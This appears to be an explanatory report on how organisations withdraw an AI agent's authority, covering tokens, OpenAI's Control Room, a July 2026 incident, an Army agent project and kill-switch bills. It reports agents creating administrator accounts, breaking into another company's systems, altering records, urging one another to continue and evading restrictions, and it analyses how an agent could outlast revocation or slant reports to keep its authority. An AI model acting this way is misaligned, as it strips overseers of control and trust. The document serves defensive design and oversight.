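2. The service looks up what the commander has authorised. It returns an access token, a short piece of data that names the agent, lists what it may do and gives the time at which the token lapses, say five minutes later. The service signs the token digitally so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
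3. The harness attaches the token to each request it sends to the firewall.
4. The firewall checks the signature, the time and the list of permitted actions, then accepts or rejects the request.
5. Shortly before the token lapses, the harness asks for a new one, and the service looks up the commander's authorisation again.

To withdraw the authority, a technician deletes the authorisation at the service, which then issues no more tokens. If this happens at 14:00, a token issued at 13:59 still has a valid signature and does not expire until 14:04. The firewall will keep accepting it until then, because it checks tokens without contacting the service.

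Technicians can close that gap by having the firewall check the token with the service on every request, so the first request after the withdrawal fails. This adds a message to every action, and the firewall must reject all of the agent's requests while the service is down. Alternatively, the service can send every system a list of cancelled tokens, and the withdrawal takes effect at each system when the list arrives. Busy systems often check once and reuse the result for a short while, which delays the withdrawal until the cached approval expires.

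Cancelling a token also cancels any delegate's copy of it, but an agent may be able to use a token to gain access that outlasts it. For example, if the token lets the agent create accounts on the firewall, those accounts have their own passwords and still work after the token is cancelled. The worst case is an agent that has copied the key the permission service uses to sign tokens. Anyone with that key can produce valid tokens that the service never issued, so technicians have to replace the key, and every legitimate token stops working too.

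Withdrawing access is simpler if each agent has its own identity. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list their agents and give each one's work an identity whose access they can revoke through their cloud provider. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, wants that identity to be separate from that of the person who launched the agent. If the base's agent worked through a sergeant's account, technicians could not cut off the agent without locking out the sergeant. OpenAI had let many of its research jobs use one shared credential for a package service, and removed it from new jobs only on 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken over the service.

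### Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes the company's central service for checking permission to use models. The service tracks every research job that uses a model, including training and evaluation, and can stop any of them. It controls whether a job may get output from a model, whereas the firewall in the base example controls what the agent may do with that output.

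ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room cuts off a job's access to a model. A new job registers with Control Room and receives an ID linked to an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. The job attaches the ID to each request for output. Before responding, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request. The job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the model.

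According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI considers job code unsuitable for critical protections because researchers write their own and change it constantly. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines instead, since all the jobs pass through a small number of them. A bug in an experiment therefore can't prevent the stop, and neither can an agent that has rewritten the experiment's code, provided it can't reach the engine.

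OpenAI promises on its page that model output will halt within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes a more exact definition, which counts the time from when Control Room receives the instruction. The delay exists because the engines have to cache approvals to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

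Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, which have separate ways to take a model down. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that when OpenAI announced the system, it was blocking unapproved requests only for its most advanced models and planned to cover the rest of its research within days. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the 35-second figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

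Stopping an agent through Control Room also does not stop scripts it has already started, because they need no further output from the model, and the agent's credentials stay valid until somebody cancels them. Control Room also cannot block output from another company's model. An agent could use such a model, since in September one in training got around OpenAI's network limits to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI does continuously check its own machines for engines started without Control Room.

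If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request until it is working again. A research laboratory can tolerate this because it loses only a few hours of experiments. At the base, the same arrangement would let an intruder switch off the defending agent by disabling the permission service.

### What the delay allows

Suppose the base's agent and its delegates together carry out ten actions a second. That is fast for a single language model, which has to produce text for each request, but not for several programs running at once. A cached approval that lasts 35 seconds then allows 350 more actions, and a token with five minutes left allows up to 3,000.

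The delays can also add up. If the permission service relies on an approval that is 34 seconds old, it may issue a fresh five-minute token just before the withdrawal reaches it. The agent then has almost 335 seconds, enough for about 3,350 actions. But five minutes is the most time a token can have left. If the commander's order comes at a random moment in the token's life, it has two and a half minutes left on average.

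Technicians who cannot shorten the delay can limit what happens during it. If the network controller accepts no more than one isolation a minute from the agent, a token that stays valid for five minutes after withdrawal allows about five isolations instead of thousands. The limit also slows the agent's response when an infection really is spreading.

The time before anyone gives the order may matter far more. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff reviewing a warning about a model must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In the September case, according to Clubic, the alert arrived within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run.

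| Source of the delay | Length | Actions at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| Cached approval, as in Control Room | 35 seconds | 350 |
| Token with five minutes left | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| Review of a warning, at OpenAI's limit | 30 minutes | 18,000 |
| Stopping the September run | 2.5 hours | 90,000 |

Replacing the five-minute token with a 35-second cache would prevent 2,650 actions. That removes most of the delay for the commander, who has already decided at 14:00, but only about 3% of it in a case like September's. OpenAI shortens the remaining delay by letting its monitoring model stop a job without waiting for a person when the problem looks serious enough, which means accepting that some stops will be mistakes.

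### Work in progress and delegates

Ending the gun's process ends its effects (4), but an agent leaves behind work at different stages. Galtea's *Cancel a job*, a page of software documentation, shows how an ordinary system handles each stage. Cancelling a queued job removes it permanently. A running job detects the cancellation signal at its next checkpoint and then starts nothing new. The system does not undo what the job has already finished.

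Cancelling a job under way is a kind of stop order, because it works only if the program checks for the signal and stops. That is enough for software that people wrote to respond to the signal. If the program is another agent, or code that an agent wrote, technicians also need to end its process or revoke its credentials.

The base's 18:00 job is still waiting, so technicians can delete it. They can also guard against jobs they don't know about by not storing credentials in scheduled jobs. Each job then has to request a token from the permission service when it starts, and the service will refuse the 18:00 job's request.

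The gun has no delegates (5), while the agent has two running and could have started others. Lu proposes that the surrounding system keep a record, which the agents cannot change, of everything each agent starts or hands on, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. After a stop command, a shutdown program uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks and revoke their access. It also disables saved instructions and altered settings that could restart the work. If the record has gaps, the program may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of catching everything.

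The permission service can produce much of this record as a by-product. If a delegate can get a token only through the agent that created it, the service can list every delegate that has one. It can also refuse to give a delegate more authority than the agent has, and when the agent's authorisation ends, the delegates' renewals fail too. An unregistered delegate would have to use the agent's token, so it would lose access when the agent does. The service can't track or cut off a delegate that needs no permission, such as a program that only uses the computer it is already running on.

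Lu also describes a case in which the order of the steps matters. A program may be set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers the task. The gun's backup battery works in much the same way. The arrangement can be innocent, since a careful technician might have installed a standby copy of the agent to take over after a crash. Whoever stops the agent has to disable the standby first. If the work must not be interrupted, a replacement they trust has to take over before the agent stops.

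An organisation will be slow to withdraw an agent's access if it starts listing the agent's keys and accounts only once the order comes. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue, before anything goes wrong, every key, service account and delegation token that an AI system uses. He also advises them to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking something else, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

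Records cannot help recall information that an agent has sent outside, so Lu puts more weight on preventing such actions than on cleaning up afterwards.

### Confirming that the agent has stopped

The signal from the lamp on the gun's panel does not depend on what people want to see (6), but an agent's status report may be wrong in a way that keeps the agent running. In July, agents had altered some of the records that OpenAI later gave to METR. People should therefore use logs that the agent cannot write to when confirming that its access has been withdrawn.

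The natural place to find them is the system the agent was acting on. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that organisations should treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as the evidence. The July investigation supports this. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could then see that they were investigating the same incident.

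Hugging Face was able to withdraw those credentials without knowing whose agents were using them, because the check was made at the receiving end. But the agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems, and an intruder with such access can often alter logs. The firewall at the base should therefore immediately copy each log entry to a machine where the agent has no account.

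A log with no new entries is still weak evidence that the agent has stopped, because the agent may be working somewhere that keeps no log. Lu proposes an independent verifier, a person or program that looks for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access. It has to be independent of both the agent and the shutdown software, since a faulty shutdown program might also wrongly report success. The verifier can also run tests, such as presenting the agent's old token to the firewall to see whether the firewall rejects it. Lu would run these checks after an urgent stop so that they never delay it.

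### Letting the authority expire

A credential with a time limit expires even if a message withdrawing it never arrives. If the link to the permission service fails at 14:00, a withdrawal can't get through, but a token set to expire at 14:05 still expires. Sherlock recommends time-limited credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

People easily confuse the expiry of an access token with the expiry of the commander's authorisation behind it. A token may last five minutes, but software renews it automatically, so a forgotten agent can keep renewing its tokens for years. Short-lived tokens only make a withdrawal take effect sooner. An authority that everybody has forgotten will end only if the commander's authorisation itself expires, and only a person should be able to renew that authorisation.

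Under expiry, an agent also gains nothing by blocking the technicians' console, because its authority ends unless the commander renews it. If authority instead continued until withdrawn, an agent that could block the console would keep its authority. But expiry gives the agent more reason to win a renewal, and the agent may write the report on which the commander bases the decision.

Suppose the mission is worth 100 to the agent and the chance that the commander will not renew is 0.3. A report that emphasizes the intruders and omits the convoy cuts that chance to 0.2, and writing it takes effort that the agent values at 1. The agent therefore gains 10 − 1 = 9 by writing it, and a rule against resisting stop orders would not apply because no stop order has been given. If the commander instead decides from the firewall's log and the supply officer's account, the slanted report does not affect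 the decision and the agent loses 1 by writing it.

Frequent renewal also strengthens the agent's position. An officer who renews twenty agents' authorisations every hour makes 480 decisions a day, one every three minutes around the clock, and will soon approve them without reading them. A few longer authorisations are probably safer than many short ones if someone considers each one carefully and can withdraw it early.

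Because the agent knows when its authority will lapse, it can schedule work to run after that. This is another reason to make every job request its own token when it starts, since neither expiry nor withdrawal would stop a job that already holds everything it needs.

### Ten days in July 2026

OpenAI's containment of its agents shows how long a withdrawal can take even for a company that made the agents and owned the machines they ran on. It had missed an earlier chance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and investigators traced the activity to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The main containment came about three weeks later:

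- 19 July: A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts in the research network. Shortly after looking into the alert, OpenAI stopped the evaluation runs in progress and began disabling the evaluation everywhere.
- 20 July: In the first hours of the day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, along with programs they had started and 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked the evaluation from running at all and cut off the research machines' outbound connections.
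- By 23 July: Staff reported that every job using that family of research models had shut down. OpenAI locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- 25 July: OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model itself, and of models derived from it.
- 29 July: OpenAI shut down one more copy from the same family, which it had found after the others. It had little traffic.

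Removing the accounts took hours, but finding everything that was running took ten days. Staff reported a shutdown on 23 July, but there was still training and use to stop on 25 July, so the shutdown was either incomplete or narrower than it sounded. Probably nobody had noticed the last copy because it did so little. A central register such as Control Room should make a copy like that easier to find, but only if every engine checks with it.

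Stopping the responsible model would not have been enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. The two sets of agents didn't need to be in contact or share a goal. An agent's authority can outlast the agent and pass to later ones, including a replacement that the operators trust. OpenAI went beyond deleting accounts and started to rebuild the compromised systems, which is slower but also removes leftover material that nobody has found.

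### Guidance from three US agencies

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their own advice on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its title refers to "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

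The agencies set out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. These are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that use such agents, as the base would.

Several of the practices match the substitutes for the six assumptions. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise operators to give agents only the access they need, to use computers once and then discard them, and to find and restrict every way an agent could restart itself or regain access later. They also advise operators to build ways to block or end an agent's activity quickly, and to design controls expecting that agents will often find the flaws in them.

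The sixth practice is to "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity". The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover failures of the monitoring system as well as misbehaviour by agents. The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume, by checking that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. OpenAI's experience in July shows why this should be a separate practice. The company let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July, two days after it found a serious compromise, and agents soon got past the new restrictions.

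The agencies define a "control incident" as significant actions by an agent that breach its operator's limits and that nobody instructed. If an intruder tricks an agent into breaching those limits, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. Yet the commander would have to withdraw the agent's authority in the same way. The co-founder of Mitiga objects in TechRadar that the agencies name four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host computer and the network) but leave out identities and tokens. He has an interest, as his company sells security services, but the objection is fair for deployed agents, because an agent that misuses a valid token may look normal on the network.

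### The full procedure at the base

Some of the work has to come before the day of the withdrawal. Suppose the base's technicians have given the agent its own identity, five-minute tokens and a limit of one isolation a minute. The permission service records every delegate. The firewall asks the service about each token and keeps the answer for up to 35 seconds, while the network controller, which carries out the isolations, checks only the signature and the time. The commander decides to withdraw the power to isolate computers and, since a complete stop followed by a narrower grant is more reliable than a partial withdrawal, the technicians proceed as follows:

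- 13:55: They take over the watch on the network themselves and disable the standby copy of the agent that would start if the agent went silent. They work from a console on a separate connection, so the agent sees none of this.
- 14:00: They send the stop order and, without waiting for a reply, delete the agent's authorisation. If the agent complies, it may recall its delegates and save them some work. If it doesn't, the firewall rejects its requests from 14:00:35 at the latest. The network controller may accept old tokens until 14:05, but the limit on isolations means that only about five more computers can lose their connections.
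- 14:01: They end the processes of the agent and its two delegates, turn off automatic restart and delete the 18:00 job.
- 14:06: A technician who took no part in the shutdown presents the old token to the firewall and the controller, and both reject it. The same technician looks for leftover programs and reads the copied logs. Rejected requests are useful here, because one that arrives after 14:01 must come from a delegate that nobody listed, and the log shows which machine sent it.
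- 14:15: The technicians restore the old firewall rules from a copy that the firewall saved before the agent began changing them. They remove any accounts the agent created. They scan the isolated computers before reconnecting them, because the agent may have been right about some of them.
- 14:30: The commander authorises a new agent to change firewall rules until 18:00. Its tokens do not cover isolation, and a rule that would cut off one of the base's own computers needs an officer's approval. Its instructions tell it not to isolate computers and to report to the duty officer if it can't stop an intruder any other way. The technicians brief it from the firewall's log, and check the old agent's notes before passing on any of them, since saved instructions could restart the work they have just stopped.
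- 18:00: The scheduler has nothing to run, and the new agent's authority lapses unless the commander renews it. The commander decides after reading the firewall's log and asking the supply officer whether the convoy got away.

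## Withdrawing authority during military operations

At 14:00 the base's technicians had a working connection, an order they knew was genuine and five quiet minutes to take over the watch. In combat, the enemy can jam the connection, forge the order or attack during the handover. Armed forces also want some agents to work where no order can reach them.

### When an order can't get through

Somebody has to decide in advance what an agent may do once it loses contact with its commander. If its authority lasts until someone withdraws it, an enemy can block the withdrawal by jamming the link. If its authority lapses unless renewed, jamming turns the agent off. Lapsing is worse for an agent that defends a base's network, because an intruder could disable the defence by cutting a cable. Continued authority is worse for an agent that attacks other networks, since it might go on doing damage after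 a ceasefire.

A compromise is to narrow the agent's authority in steps while the link is down. The base's agent might keep all its powers for the first ten minutes, then lose the power to isolate computers, and after an hour be able to block only the addresses on a list the commander approved beforehand. The firewall and the network controller would have to apply these steps using their own clocks, because the permission service could no longer reach them. Eurasia Review proposes a similar principle for military AI: a system's permission to act should shrink when it can no longer confirm that a critical input is reliable. An enemy who jammed the link for an hour would still weaken the defence but could not remove it at once.

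An agent that is out of contact can still check a signed order that reaches it indirectly, as long as it already has the means to verify the signature. The order also needs a date or serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine one and send it again later. How much proof the agent should demand depends on its job. An attacking agent should stop on weaker evidence than the base's agent, because the commander loses a mission if a forged order stops the attacking agent but may lose the network if one stops the base's agent.

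### An agent that reports as little as possible

ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army project, would make losing contact part of the design. Sam Biddle reported on the project in The Intercept on 19 October 2026, using documents that the Army had circulated to possible contractors. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, it is officially called the Agentic C2 Framework Tool (C2 means command and control). Army Cyber Command is developing it with the Army's cyber innovation centre and a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia.

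A public notice of 16 July asked companies for papers on a tool that could navigate a network by itself and identify and neutralise targets. The non-profit's project page requires the tool to work in air-gapped networks, which are not connected to any other network, and states that it "must operate with minimal human oversight". A question-and-answer document for contractors describes the missions as mainly offensive and defines neutralising a target as deleting it or disabling it temporarily or permanently. The agents should report back as little as possible, hide any transmissions they have to make, and destroy themselves when they finish. In a scenario the Army showed to vendors in June, an agent on a laptop finds other devices on the same network and makes copies of itself to run on a tablet and two kinds of desktop computer.

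The project is at an early stage. The Army held an assessment event from 6 to 8 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* reports that the organisers reviewed 65 proposals, heard presentations from five companies and chose one candidate on 8 October for a future contract. That last detail is less certain than the rest because it comes from a French technology site summarising another outlet.

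Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether an operator could recall an agent after launch, or whether its copies would have the same limits as the original.

The project differs greatly from the Army's description of its current practice. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that Lieutenant General Eubank said in August that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that the command had not let any agent take on risk by itself. His statement is compatible with the contractor documents, because he was talking about agents already in use and the documents describe a tool that the Army hopes to buy.

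### Limits fixed before launch

After launching an agent that has to stay hidden in an enemy network, a commander could not rely on being able to withdraw its authority. Firewalls usually block messages that a program inside the network hasn't requested, so the agent would have to request any update. Each request is a transmission that the enemy might notice, so the agent can seldom check whether its authority still stands. In an air-gapped network, it can't check at all. A code that the agent must receive before it can do harm, as with a permissive action link, would need the same contact.

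An agent on an enemy's network also operates without the independent checks that protect the base. The technicians own nothing there, so they have no firewall to block the agent's requests. The agent's limits have to travel with it, in a harness that runs on whatever computer it has reached. They should not be only in the model's instructions, because they would then depend on the agent's compliance.

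The most important limit is on time. A chain of copies can run forever if each new copy of an agent starts with a fresh 48 hours. Copies that inherit the original's end time all stop together, provided that the harness also counts elapsed time and doesn't rely on the clock of an enemy computer.

Limits on where an agent may operate are harder to write. A list of internal addresses does not identify a network, because private networks all over the world reuse the same ranges. A hospital and an enemy headquarters may each have a machine at the same address. The limits also have to cover the agent's route. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked whether such an agent would pass through a US water utility because the enemy had set up there, "and take that down too?"

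The Army's documents mention "predefined triggers" that set what and where to attack. If the harness checks for an exact match to the trigger, the agent is similar to the base's gun, and an enemy may defeat it by renaming a server. If the trigger is a description such as "the server that directs the enemy's drones", the agent has to interpret it. William Marcellino, who researches military AI at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that armed forces can trust a 19-year-old corporal with live rounds because the corporal knows enough about the world to recognise what not to do, and that current public AI lacks this knowledge.

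### Self-deletion and the self-destruct timer

Armed forces have long dealt with weapons they can't recall. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. A later treaty requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

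Self-deletion is meant to do for an agent what a timer does for a mine. A mine's timer works whether or not the mine has met a target, and it is easy to test by running a thousand timers. The Army's agents would delete themselves when their work was done, so someone or something has to judge when that is. If the model decides, an agent inclined to finish tasks may keep finding more to do. A fixed end time in the harness avoids this.

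A failed timer also matters less in a mine than in an agent that copies itself. If an agent has made 2,000 copies and self-deletion fails one time in a thousand, the rate the treaty allows for mines after 120 days, about two copies would survive. Two live mines would endanger anyone who stepped on them, but they could not multiply. Two surviving agents could make more copies, and they would have no battery to run down because they draw power from the machines they are on. The harness should therefore switch off copying well before the end time, through a separate mechanism, so that an agent that fails to delete itself cannot spread.

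In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar argue that military AI cyber agents resist containment "in ways no physical system can" because they can replicate and hide in many places at once. The comparison with mines supports their argument. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons offer little help because the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 exempts cyberspace capabilities.

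Self-deletion also leaves the commander unable to tell from an agent's silence whether it has deleted itself or is still working quietly. If the agent erases its traces, it erases the evidence that it stopped, and the only independent records would be on the enemy's computers.

### Stopping a defence during an attack

The base's agent stays in contact, but withdrawing its authority can be the wrong decision even when the agent is at fault. Suppose the base loses 3 an hour because the agent's isolations delay the convoy. Without any defence, the network would lose 1 an hour on a quiet day and 20 during an attack, and people working without the agent can prevent half of that loss. Stopping the agent would therefore lose the base 0.5 an hour on a quiet day and 10 during an attack. If the commander puts the chance of an attack above about 26%, it is better to accept the delays.

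Whether a commander should stop the agent depends partly on whether people have practised working without it. If they could prevent 80% of the losses, stopping the agent would lead to losses of 0.2 on a quiet day and 4 during an attack, and the commander could justify stopping it unless the chance of an attack exceeded about 74%. Eurasia Review recommends such practice so that dependence on the AI never makes it impractical to withdraw its authority.

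The figures assume that the commander knows what is wrong with the agent and can estimate the chance of an attack. If the agent supplies the only evidence that an attack is under way, its report is a reason not to withdraw its authority. Another sensor, or a person who reads the network traffic, needs to confirm the attack. The agent also has the wrong incentive, because its mission is worth most during an attack and it has the most to lose by stopping then.

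### Who can switch off the model

The commander controls the agent's credentials, but a company usually supplies the model. In March 2026 a senior Pentagon official objected that Anthropic's model could stop in the middle of an operation. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump had ordered the government to stop using the company's AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the company a "supply chain risk", as Defense Daily reported.

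Anthropic held that its models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In court filings that month, it also denied that it could switch off or alter a model on the military's systems during an operation.

Whether the official's fear is realistic depends on where the model runs. If the agent sends its requests to the supplier's servers, the supplier can cut it off in seconds. The supplier's classifiers can also block requests automatically, which may be the more likely failure in network defence, where legitimate work resembles hacking. If the model runs on the military's computers, the supplier can't cut off the agent or block its requests unless it has kept some form of access. But without that access, a supplier that discovers dangerous behaviour in its model has to persuade the military to withdraw it.

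Governments can also interrupt the supply of AI models. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. Businesses face a similar uncertainty, and IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut off AI that is built into a company's software.

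The military has a good case for controlling when a model that is defending something is shut off, since it knows what else depends on the model at that moment. But the supplier sees failures across all its customers, so there is also a good case for letting it insist that a faulty model be retired. A contract could provide for both by requiring the supplier to give notice and the military to switch to a second model before the first stops. The military would have to test the second model too, since it would have learned tendencies of its own.

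### Drills for groups of agents

Under Homeland Security Newswire's November 2026 proposal for stand-down drills, no organisation, especially one in national security or critical infrastructure, should give agents any access to its systems until it is sure they will obey an order to stop. No number of drills can make anyone sure of that. If a base runs 60 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Drills can establish more firmly that the agents lose access whether or not they obey.

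Testing the agents as a group matters because they can affect one another's response to a stop order. In July, some of OpenAI's agents urged others to continue, and some obeyed orders to hold from agents with no authority over them. At the base, technicians could send the stop order only to the main agent and see whether its delegates stop too. They could repeat the drill with the link cut, during a simulated attack, and with a forged order that the agents should ignore. The agents should be able to exchange messages throughout, as they would in real work.

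Eurasia Review suggests failing any agent that completes its task only by an unauthorised workaround. It says the program offices that run military purchases should measure how long it takes to revoke authority across the whole system, and should check for occasional delays that miss a critical safety deadline, since a good average can hide them. A new model, tool or permission should lead to a fresh assessment before the agent's authority grows. If the base takes each new model within 30 days, as the Department of War wants, it would need two drills a day to complete 60 before the next model arrives.

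### The interruption deadline

A stop that works in a drill must also come soon enough. Under the standard that Eurasia Review proposes for defence, accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside a system's authority "within the time the mission requires". That time starts when the problem does and includes noticing it, deciding what to do, intervening and confirming that the intervention worked. Each system needs its own deadline, based on the harm it could cause.

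Suppose the base's supply office can keep loading the convoy until the agent has isolated 20 of its computers. At the limit of one isolation a minute, that takes 20 minutes. The base's response might go like this:

| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A clerk finds several computers offline and calls the duty officer | 8 |
| Decide | The officer checks that there is no infection and withdraws the authority | 5 |
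| Deliver | The agent's last token lapses at the network controller | 5 |
| Confirm | A technician presents the old token and the controller rejects it | 3 |
| Total | | 21 |

If everything works, the isolations stop after 18 minutes and the convoy gets away. But the technician doesn't know this until minute 21, so the base misses its deadline by a minute. If the withdrawal had failed, the loading would already have stopped by then, with no time for a second attempt.

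Technicians could shorten the delivery stage by having the network controller check each token with the permission service and keep the answer for 35 seconds, as the firewall does. The total would fall to about 16.6 minutes, leaving more than three minutes for another attempt. They could also extend the deadline by limiting isolations to one every 90 seconds, which would give the base 30 minutes but slow the response to a real infection.

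Without a rate limit, agents that take ten actions a second could isolate the 20 computers in two seconds, too fast for any human to respond. Real responses can also be slower than the base's. Eurasia Review reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers by its agents on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That was quick by the standards of that summer, but it might be three times as long as the convoy has. When events move too fast for people to respond, the limits have to be in place beforehand, and the AI must not be able to change them.

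The standard distinguishes between systems that exceeded their authority, systems that people could not contain in time, and systems for which evidence is missing. When evidence is missing, control is unverified, and Eurasia Review argues that the organisation should reduce the system's permissions until it can show that they are still justified and enforceable. A commander who applied this rule to an agent like the one the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE could hardly ever launch it, because the agent would report little and delete itself afterwards. The Army could answer that the rule suits agents that defend one's own networks, and that attacks depend on secrecy. But secrecy is also a reason to set tighter limits before launch, because nobody will be able to check the agent later.

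### Two bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could appeal, but it would have to comply in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

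Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, pursuit of a goal the developer or operator did not intend, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Under the text, the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred before using the power, although Lieu's office describes the power as applying to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

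The AI kill switch bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill. The break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Since the bill defines red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment", a lawyer could argue that the exception stopped applying when the agents reached another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so that part of the exception might still apply.

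The bill never mentions the armed forces. It covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and only if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. The Army would not be covered when it ran its own agent, and a small contractor building an attack tool probably wouldn't be either. A large supplier whose model powered the base's agent would be covered, and the bill does not exempt its military customers. The Secretary could therefore order the supplier to cut off a model that was defending a base. The bill would require suppliers to keep the kind of ability that the Pentagon official objected to, and that Anthropic says it lacks on the military's systems. It is unclear how this duty would apply to a copy running on an isolated military network.

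The bill is more realistic about machines than most rules for stop buttons, because its sponsors expect that a model may resist a shutdown or hide what it is doing. Government auditors would check that a company had carried out an order. The Secretary would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and could require companies to be able to move customers to a backup system.

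The bill still treats authority as if it were held in one place. Stopping a model's output does not cancel its scheduled jobs and scripts or revoke its credentials in customers' systems, and the bill does not require anyone to trace or cancel them. It also assumes that the company still controls the copy causing the trouble. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models may anticipate a shutdown and copy themselves elsewhere or disable the switch, and Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today". An attacking agent that carried its own model into an enemy's network would be beyond the supplier's control from the start.

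Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might do only the minimum the government requires. His point about speed is convincing for the convoy, which has 20 minutes, because the Secretary would have to consult two other officials before giving an order. It is weaker for the Hugging Face agents, which were active for weeks. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

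The Senate bill is Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which he described as requiring a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using the switch. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

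If the bill is as broad as Kennedy's description, it would apply to a model sold to the Army, and the seller would control the switch. The seller could then stop the base's agent during an attack without a government order. The commander would need a second model ready and people who had practised defending the network without an agent.
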